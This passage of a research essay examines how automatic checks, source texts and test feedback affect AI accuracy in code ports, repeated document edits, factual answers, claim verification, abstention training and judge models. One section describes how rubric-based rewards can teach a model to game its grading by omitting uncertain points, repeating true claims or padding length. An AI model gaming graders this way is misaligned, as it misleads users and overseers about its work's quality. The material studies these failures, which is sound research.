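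A program compares the final document with the original by a method written for that field. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while 0.2 kg counts as the same amount. The model never sees the score. Each test has ten round trips, or 20 edits:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs that lost at least 10 points in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
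| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost about 25% of the content on average, even though the document they started with contained everything they needed to preserve. Later edits, however, worked from the model's own earlier output, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped an entry while splitting the accounts, the session that merged the files could not restore it. An agent porting a program, by contrast, can go back to the old code at any time.

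About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, while the others left the documents almost intact. A user who spot-checks the first few edits could therefore find nothing wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which counting the entries might reveal. The strongest models usually kept the entries but introduced errors into them.

Document size also affected scores, as size does for ports. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens. The tests also included distracting files on related topics that the edits did not need. Removing these files raised GPT-5.4's usual score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

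Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of their Python files after 20 edits, although they could not run any code in the main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. This counts against the view that models handle code well because they can test it. Training is a more likely explanation, since developers can reward code automatically. Laban and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also found higher scores for repetitive, highly structured documents, such as chess records and descriptions of molecules. Python files are also structured and are very common in training text, so the result does not isolate the effect of rewards.

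### A check without a source, and neither

In mathematics, a model may have only the statement of a theorem to work from. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof and reports where it fails, so the model can try again. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since proved open conjectures with computer-checked proofs. A strict check can evidently make up for the lack of a source text. However, people had translated the Olympiad problems into Lean's language, and the checker cannot verify that such a translation keeps the original meaning.

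Closed-book questions give a model no source to consult and no way to check its answer. On AA-Omniscience, even the most accurate model got about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis published some of the questions and kept the others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two groups differed by only 0.2 points, so the models do not seem to have memorised the published ones.

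A model that writes excellent code in an agent loop cannot run anything when it answers the benchmark's software questions, so it has to remember the names of obscure functions. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test gives an idea of how often memory fails. Without search, 25.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's programming answers and 32.2% of GPT-5.2's included a package, function or command that does not exist.

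Agents built on the same two models were tested on RepoMod-Bench, where they could use a compiler, and at least 95% of their ports compiled. The models had the same knowledge of programming in both tests, but an invented function in a port usually produces an error message. The comparison is rough because Fan and colleagues chose questions that tend to produce mistakes, and because a porting agent can see from the old program which functions it needs.

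### Taking test feedback away from coding agents

The best evidence on feedback comes from experiments that remove it and change little else. Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues removed ReCodeAgent's test-running agent and kept the programs, the underlying model and the other three agents the same. The pass rate fell from 86.5% to about 56%.

Feedback therefore mattered a great deal, but so did preparation, since removing the planning agent or the analysis agent reduced performance nearly as much. Each version was run only once, so the differences between these reductions may be due to chance. The testing agent had also written extra tests and triggered rounds of repair, so removing it took away that work as well as the information it provided.

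Extra work seems to achieve less when the agent has no test results. When Claude Code went back to its ten ports in the RepoMod-Bench trial, their average score rose by 11 points, but almost nine of those points came from the repair to tokei. The other nine ports gained little more than two points each on average.

Tools alone don't replace a check either. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 edits, the models scored about 6 points lower on average than without tools, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. The models could run programs, but they had no ready-made test for whether the accounts still contained every payment. They made 8 to 12 tool calls per task on average and mostly had to read two to five times as much text. GPT-5.4 ran code in 45% of its tool calls, compared with 10% for the older GPT-4.1, so newer models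 or a better agent program might make better use of the same tools.

These results concern agents from 2025 and early 2026. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on its first attempt, so the tests have fewer to catch. Nobody has measured how well the leading models of late 2026 would do on a port the size of Bun without the tests.

### Adding documents and search to factual questions

For factual questions, the corresponding experiment is to give the model something to read. *The FACTS Leaderboard* measured memory, search and the use of supplied documents for 15 models in late 2025:

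| Model | From memory | With search | Long answer from a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

All 15 models scored higher on the search questions than on the memory questions. The gap between the best and worst models was also smaller, at 24 points with search and 61 from memory. The two columns use different questions, so GPT-5 mini's rise from 16.0% to 67.9% does not mean that search corrected half of its answers. The memory scores also do not separate wrong answers from declined questions.

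Thirteen of the 15 models did worse with a supplied document than with search, even though they didn't have to find the document themselves. The grading probably explains this. A search question usually needs a short answer, while a long answer from a document has to be grounded in that document throughout, and each additional statement is another chance to go beyond the source.

Image questions had the lowest scores, with a best result of 46.9%. One question shows a locomotive and asks when it was introduced. The reference answer is 1949, but one language model dated the locomotive's model line to 1939 and the engine itself to 1945. The picture shows the number on the front, but the date has to come from memory. The image scores may be too low, because human raters agreed with only 63% of the contradictions that the automatic judge flagged.

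HalluHard gives a cleaner comparison because the questions are the same with and without search. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. Supplying text reduced errors from missing knowledge. Errors in using the text remained, such as claims that the cited paper did not support, and the models had no compiler to reject them.

### The comparisons side by side

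In several of these tests, an automatic check existed but only the examiners could use it:

| Task | Source text supplied | Automatic check available | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun | Yes | Yes | Compiler and tests | All visible tests passed; 19 regressions by July |
| ReCodeAgent, complete | Yes | Yes | Up to five rounds of test results | 86.5% of tests passed |
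| ReCodeAgent without its testing agent | Yes | Yes, but unused | No reports of failed tests | About 56% of tests passed |
| RepoMod-Bench ports | Yes | For examiners only | Compiler | 30% to 48% of hidden tests passed |
| Translation at WMT25 | Yes | Only unreliable scores | None | Human versions in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs |
| 20 edits, average of 52 fields | Yes, at the start | For examiners only | None | Three strongest models lost about 25% |
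| 20 edits to Python files | Yes, at the start | For examiners only | None | 17 of 19 models kept at least 98% |
| Machine-checked proofs | No | Yes | Proof checker | Olympiad problems in 2024, open conjectures since |
| Closed-book facts | No | For examiners only | None | Highest accuracy 68%, with 22% wrong |
| Long factual answers with search | Found by the model | For examiners only | Search results | Hallucination rates of 30% and 38% |

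The rows differ in difficulty and scoring, so only neighbouring rows about the same task allow a close comparison. The two ReCodeAgent rows suggest that feedback matters while an agent works. The two rows about edits show that a model can do very well without feedback, at least on short Python files. In translation, models also rivalled people without a reliable check.

A source text seems to help most with tasks that a model can finish in one careful pass. Feedback becomes more valuable as the work gets longer, because an undetected mistake stays in the material and later steps build on it. In DELEGATE-52, each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Ports of hundreds of thousands of lines of code are far longer than either test, which may be why the production teams depended so heavily on their test suites.

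The registration question is short, and the chatbot can use the state's page as a source. By this reasoning, a chatbot that opens the right page should usually do well without a checker, and the better products in the voting audits did. It is weaker at finding the current page, noticing which conditions apply and asking about what the user left out. These weaknesses are more like the nurse sentence than a failed compilation.

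### Does training on checkable tasks make models guess more?

Training with verifiable rewards might both help with code and harm factual answers. Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues found with benchmarks, but in training, the reward changes the model directly.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement training could reduce the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80%. Mixing some unanswerable problems into the training restored much of the models' tendency to decline them.

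*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result on factual questions. Models that first learned from worked examples and were then trained with verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less, while models that had only one of these stages tended to do worse. The two studies measure different things, since a model can get better at recalling facts and still be too willing to attempt a problem that has no solution. Both suggest that the rest of the training matters as much as the reward.

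The FACTS results from OpenAI's models are also mixed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1, released the same month, is a more conventional model. o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 from memory (57.1% against 51.5%) and with search (74.8% against 64.6%), but lower with supplied documents (36.2% against 45.6%). On images, o3 covered more of the essential facts but also contradicted the reference more often. The later GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, scored 69.6% with supplied documents, so such training does not always lead to a low score there. The models also differ in ways that OpenAI has not published, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

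### The dispute over a "growing chasm"

Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI performs better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. They question forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research, because most tests behind those forecasts use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own project, CRUX, agents had to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

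This is good evidence of a gap in 2026, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing growth would require measuring performance on both kinds of task at two different times. Acceptance of a paper is also all-or-nothing, like passing every test on a port, so agents could improve a great deal before a reviewer accepted anything.

Progress on professional work seems to count against the claim. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial analysis, and experts compare the results with a professional's work without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, it was reporting 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2. No test suite decides these comparisons, so automatic checks during the work cannot explain the rise.

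GDPval's grading is open-ended, but its tasks are much less so at the start, because someone else has already chosen the problem, written the instructions and collected the files. Graders see the finished document and don't learn whether the client lost money by following it. A confidently written memo with one invented figure could win a comparison if the grader doesn't trace the figure to its source. The version run by Artificial Analysis gives models a web browser and a command line, and turns blind comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. These ratings show which model's work graders prefer, but not how often that work is good enough to use.

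Research tasks bear more directly on the dispute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Unlike the CRUX result, this is a trend over several generations of models, and it concerns a skill that people often call judgment or taste.

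But comparing efficiency requires a common measure of how far each attempt got. The models could choose their experiments, and the outcome was measurable. The tasks also came ready-made, whereas the agents in CRUX had to persuade reviewers that their work was worth publishing. Both results can be correct, because models may already choose experiments well when progress towards a goal can be measured numerically and still be poor at producing research that experts accept.

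DELEGATE-52 offers one direct look at the trend because it gives the same kind of test to code and to other documents. The average score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, models that Laban and colleagues place 16 months apart. Most models already score at least 98% on Python, so further gains elsewhere can only narrow the difference on this benchmark. That narrowing would partly reflect the ceiling on Python scores, and harder Python tasks might show continued progress that the present ones cannot measure.

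The answer also depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose that over a year a model's score rises from 90% to 99% on verifiable tasks and from 50% to 75% on open-ended ones. The difference in scores falls from 40 points to 24, but the error rate on open-ended tasks goes from five times the rate on verifiable ones to 25 times. Someone deciding which work to leave unsupervised would compare the error rates and see the gap widen. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models and better agent programs, which would provide the later measurements needed to test their claim.

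## Experiments in making factual answers checkable

Researchers have tried to build checks for factual answers that work somewhat like the test suite for a software port. The most direct method splits an answer into individual claims and checks each one against a source. This catches many false statements, but an answer can pass every check and still mislead.

### Checking one claim at a time

Suppose that on 26 October 2026 a Michigan resident asks whether it is too late to register to vote. A chatbot replies: "The election is on 3 November. Michigan's deadline for registering online or by mail was 19 October. People who registered by then can vote at their polling place on Election Day." A claim checker would handle this reply in five steps:

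1. A language model splits the reply into claims. The second sentence contains two, one about online registration and one about mail, so there are four in all.
2. The model rewrites each claim to make sense by itself. "People who registered by then" becomes "People in Michigan who registered by 19 October 2026".
3. A search finds sources, such as the state's page on registration.
4. A model decides whether the sources support each claim.
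5. The score is the share of claims that have support.

All four claims are true, so the reply scores 100%. But it leaves out that residents can still register in person at their clerk's office, so most readers would conclude they had missed their chance. Suppose the chatbot added that residents can register at the office until 9 p.m. on Election Day, when the correct time is 8 p.m. The reply would then contain six claims, five of them true, and its score would fall to 83% even though it had become more useful. *TriQua* (2026) points out that in FActScore, the system that made the method popular, a shorter answer can score higher by making fewer claims.

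The splitting can also go wrong. Late registration in Michigan requires proof of residency, and if the model drops that condition, it checks a broader claim than the chatbot made. *MedScore* (2025) lists omitted conditions among the faults that occur when models split up medical answers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model that splits too little may accept a long claim because the evidence supports part of it. The model may also replace information in the text with what it learned in training. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found this in only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims when the instructions did not invite corrections.

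An account can also be false even when each claim in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell the events of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, then they break up and Amy goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

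A good checker should score a true summary above an altered one. FActScore, which checks each claim separately, did so about 50% of the time when run on the small model GPT-4o-mini, no better than chance. The same model did so 64% of the time when it judged each text as a whole. Zheng and her colleagues got better results from claim-by-claim checking when they also checked the order of events, but a text can mislead in many other ways.

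Claims about numbers are easier to check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking methods, describes VeriFin, which looks up figures in filed financial data and passes the arithmetic to a solver. A solver is a program that tests whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92 (1% to 15%).

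### Checking research reports

Chatbots now also write long research reports, and even specialists find these hard to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level researchers to judge claims from reports in their own fields. The claims included 143 tests with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. The researchers knew that some claims were tests, but not which ones. They judged 60.8% of the tests correctly, whereas someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the tests were true claims, so at least 33 of the researchers' 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they accepted.

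Huang and colleagues then compared automatic checkers on 621 claims, including the 143 tests. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall they published:

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which splits claims and reads search extracts | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 20% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 77% |
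| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | About 20% |

SAFE often rejected claims because it found no matching extract, while GPT-Researcher tended to accept any source on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and then queries each one in detail.

Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test were unsupported. If DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 does as well on those as on the planted errors, deleting every claim it rejects would raise the share of supported claims from 73% to about 93%, but would also remove 8% of the supported claims. The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

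### What a citation adds

A citation shows readers where to check a claim, and a model can do the checking too. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses a model judge to compare each claim with its cited source, checking each citation separately when there are several. Claims often fail such checks. In Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test, the cited source did not support 30% to 52% of claims about research papers, even when the models answering had web search.

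*DeepResearchEval* (2026) notes that a citation check skips claims without citations and tests whether the source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Huang and colleagues add that a source that supports the claim may still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

The time a citation saves is easier to estimate for research claims than for everyday questions. Fan's two students already had the cited sources and took about five minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues' experts and staff often had to find the evidence themselves, and they spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. Those 25 minutes include preparation and repeated rounds of checking, so the 20-minute difference overstates the time a citation saves. A citation mainly spares readers the search for evidence, and they still have to understand the source.

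For the Michigan question, a chatbot could link to the state's page and quote the sentence about 19 October. The reader could confirm the date in seconds, but would have to read the rest of the page to learn about registering in person.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Another approach is to get the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the question states how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. For example, a right answer might score 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Under these rules, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the incentive is the same as with a three-point penalty for errors.

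Kalai and colleagues tested this with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, and if the two answers disagreed, it abstained. When the question stated that there was no penalty, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, "no penalty" stated | Score, one-point penalty stated |
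|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors for all four models, but a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it. When the scoring is stated, the safeguard helps in every case. The gains in the middle column are partly a result of the design, because the safeguard never abstains there.

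With one exception, the models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Small models hardly respond to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which increases the penalty, changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the penalty, so a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model has taken the penalty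 into account.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. A program asked the model whether its own answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was correct, and released the answer only if that probability was high enough. At a threshold of 50%, the program released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 90%, it released 4%, and 89% of those were right. But the conversion has to suit the questions. When Moon set the conversion with one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than always abstaining.

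Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that people who use chatbots rarely state how sure they want the answer to be.

### Training models to decline

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with −1 for anything but a right answer. If a model's attempts at a question are all either wrong or abstentions, the second scheme scores them equally and teaches it nothing, while the first makes abstaining more likely. These are averages over four sets of questions, with retrieved documents to read:

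| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None of this kind | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Credit for abstaining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None of this kind | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy only | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Credit for abstaining | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

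Training that gave credit for abstaining lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 points compared with accuracy-only training, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 to 36 points. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 times the benefit of a right one.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff for a method that bases the reward on retrieved evidence. Qwen3-8B lost less than 15% of its right answers, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

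Rewards of this kind can also make a model stop answering. *KARL* (2026) describes a rapid rise in abstention, with falling accuracy, under the same 1, 0 and −1 scheme. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training lowers *a*, the probability that the model answers. Because the model shares much of its computation across questions, *a* also falls for questions it could get right. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but both this pull and the reward's effect are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, training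 does almost nothing to make it start again.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On questions it could answer, the typical probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering. They had chosen the mix of questions to meet the conditions for collapse, so ordinary training may avoid it, as Wei and colleagues' training did.

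Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence *c*, and to hide low-confidence answers only after training. The reward for the report is

1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports 80% earns 0.96 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, and on average it earns most by reporting its true chance of being right.

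Used alone, this reward can favor wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but one that is always wrong and reports 0% scores a perfect 1. Training therefore also needs a large enough reward for correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combined the two rewards and found much better calibration with little loss of accuracy. In Che and colleagues' runs with the small model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers confident enough to show rose from 47% to about 80%.

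### A second model as judge

Most of these experiments rely on a language model to grade answers. How well it does depends largely on what it can consult:

| What the judge could consult | Task | Verdicts that were right or matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| A stored answer | Short replies, in Moon's test | 97.1% |
| The cited source | Claims in HalluHard | 87.9% |
| The web | Research claims, in Huang and colleagues' test | 87.2% |
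| Only its memory | True and false sentences | 74.0% |

The tasks and models differ, so the order matters more than the exact gaps. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), the source of the last row, tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old. The model caught 58% of the false sentences when it reasoned first and 23% when it didn't.

Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, shows how much a judge can owe to the material it has. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked 29 models for his own biography, marked the errors and compiled a list of them. Judge models then received the list and had to find those errors in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro did best. Of the errors it flagged, 98.7% were real (its precision), and it found 87.5% of the errors that were there (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

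F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.93.

GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.29 on the same task. Even the best judge could not have found an error missing from the list. Without the list, Gemini 3 Pro made four errors of its own in the biography, including a wrong year for the doctorate and an invented research post at McGill University.

A model that judges another model's answer will approve any mistake the two share. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, five of six models gave Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature. If one of those five had written the answer and another of the six had judged it against its own answer, four of the five possible judges would have approved it. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking on Chinese misinformation, found that models often failed to recognise that their knowledge was out of date.

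People and models may share fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues had experts review an agent's verdicts. In the first round, the experts were initially wrong on 39% of the test claims and the agent on 27%. Both were wrong on 11.2%, close to the 10.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. After reading the agent's reasons, the experts corrected more than half of their own mistakes, but none of the mistakes they shared with it. After two more rounds with better agents, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%.

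### Rubrics as rewards

For long answers, developers can replace the single stored answer with a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge model checks one by one. A legal memo might have to name the governing law, apply it to the client's facts and mention a filing deadline. The share of requirements met can serve as a reward in training.

A model trained this way learns whatever earns marks, so each weakness in the grading can become a habit:

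- If the score is the share of true claims, the model can leave out anything uncertain, however important.
- It can also repeat itself. *MedScore* warns that repeated claims distort the score. An answer with three true claims out of four scores 75%, and stating one of the true claims twice more raises this to 83%.
- If the judge checks only the form of citations, a well-formed reference to an irrelevant source earns the same marks as a good one.
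- Kalai and colleagues note that model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which rewards length.

These rewards also let a model offset an invented fact by doing well on other requirements. A memo that meets 19 of 20 requirements but relies on an invented court case would score 95%. The version of Harvey's legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

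This rule is closer to how a law firm would treat such a memo, but it also makes each extra statement riskier. If every statement has a 0.5% chance of being a material hallucination, a memo with 40 statements has an 82% chance of containing none, and a memo with 80 has a 67% chance. The list of requirements limits how much a model can reduce this risk by writing less. The rule also depends on the judge noticing hallucinations, which is easier here because the judge has the case files.

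### Questions that remain uncheckable

Some questions have no answer that a checker could look up. In its summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI concludes that for this reason a model's accuracy will never reach 100%, however large the model is or however well it can search.

Advice often depends on facts the user has not given. A checker can confirm every statement in a reply about a medical treatment without knowing whether the treatment suits the person who asked. The best reply may be to ask about the person's other illnesses or medicines, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give no credit for asking.

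A forecast can only be checked later, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether it was reasonable. If a chatbot gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Checking whether about 70 out of a hundred such forecasts come true tests the chatbot, but it doesn't help someone who has to act on a single forecast today.

A checker can settle some of the facts in a disputed question. It could confirm how many people a polling station turned away for lack of identification, but not whether preventing fraud justifies turning them away. Similarly, when the evidence in a scientific dispute is incomplete, Huang and colleagues' checker can compare published studies but cannot run a new experiment.

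Sources can also be wrong, including those that examiners use. When DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the stored verdicts in SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims, Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases and found that many of the verdicts were faulty or ambiguous. Their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Monperrus used his own life as the test because public sources may contain errors. If a university page gave the wrong year for his doctorate, a chatbot could repeat the error, cite the page and pass both a claim check and a citation check.

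## Who checks the work when these systems are deployed

The checks described so far all take time or money. The two students in Fan and colleagues' study needed about five minutes to compare each claim with its cited source, and DeepFact-Eval cost up to $1.16 per claim. Whether a check is worth doing depends mainly on how often the system is wrong, how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it.

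### When checking pays

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a chatbot's answer saves its user 20 minutes of work. Checking the answer takes 15 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an error that gets through costs 600 minutes. If *e* is the error rate, the average gain per answer in minutes is

- without checking: 20 − 600*e*
- with checking: 20 − 15 − 60*e*

| Error rate | Gain without checking | Gain with checking | Better choice | Errors that get through per 1,000 answers |
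|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −10 minutes | 2 minutes | Check | 5 |
| 1% | 14 minutes | 4.4 minutes | Don't check | 10 |

Checking is the better choice when the error rate is above about 2.8%. At 5%, the user catches one error in about every 22 checks, which take five and a half hours and prevent a loss of ten hours. At 1%, catching one error takes about 111 checks, or nearly 28 hours, and prevents the same ten-hour loss.

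A user who follows this calculation stops checking when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. The average gain rises from 2 minutes to 14, so the user is right to stop. But twice as many errors now get through, because the user no longer checks for them.

The result changes again if other people bear part of the loss. Suppose the user bears only 100 of the 600 minutes. At a 5% error rate, the user gains 15 minutes per answer without checking and only 4.5 by checking, so the user doesn't check. Counting everyone's time, each unchecked answer still loses 10 minutes on average.

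### One check used thousands of times

In a software port, the same check can run on every piece of work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that engineers spend 200 hours building a test suite that catches 90% of errors and takes almost no time to run. If agents use it on 10,000 pieces of work, the building time comes to 1.2 minutes per piece. With the other figures unchanged and an error rate of 1%, the average gain is 18.2 minutes, compared with 14 without the suite. The suite saves more time than it takes to build at any error rate above about 0.2%. If agents used it only 100 times, the building time would be two hours per piece, and the suite would not be worth building.

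A company whose chatbot answers a registration question for thousands of voters could better afford to compile every state's rules and keep them up to date than a single voter with that question could.

Anthropic estimates that porting a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million in engineering work over four years, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. It advises teams to spend most of their human hours at the start, on the translation rules and the trial run. Smaller models can then write much of the code, while the largest model reviews it and writes the rules that other agents follow. When the same fault keeps appearing, the team changes the rule behind it and has the agents rewrite the affected files.

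Human review has not sped up the way writing code has. If an engineer could carefully review 400 lines an hour, the million lines that the Bun port added would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The agents wrote and repaired them in 11 days. Teams therefore either spend most of their budget on review or rely on the automatic check, which is safe only if they have put enough work into that check.

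### How often people open the sources

Google's AI Overviews are written summaries that appear above many search results, with links to their sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of the searches produced an Overview, and people clicked a source it cited in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

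PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. The method does have weaknesses. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some Overviews may have differed from the ones people saw, and they counted clicks on at most three sources per Overview. Many searches, such as one for the spelling of a word, also need no check. But these weaknesses would have to be very large for clicking on sources to be common, given that the measured rate was 1%.

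People check little even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine chatbots and judge their accuracy. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates among the nine. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. With only 12 students, the exact percentages mean little, but the low rates are consistent with the browsing data.

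Survey evidence is more reassuring. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a representative survey of 1,000 US users of AI, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. This is compatible with the browsing data, since someone who sees 100 Overviews and opens one source can truthfully report checking some of the time. People may also check the answers that matter most to them, which would not be visible in a rate per visit.

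Labels showing a chatbot's confidence or sources don't seem to be a good substitute for checking its answers. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with or without such labels. The labels had a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Interviews suggest one reason is that people understood the labels differently. Some took 85% confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot, though the results aren't favorable to the product.

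### Checking without catching the error

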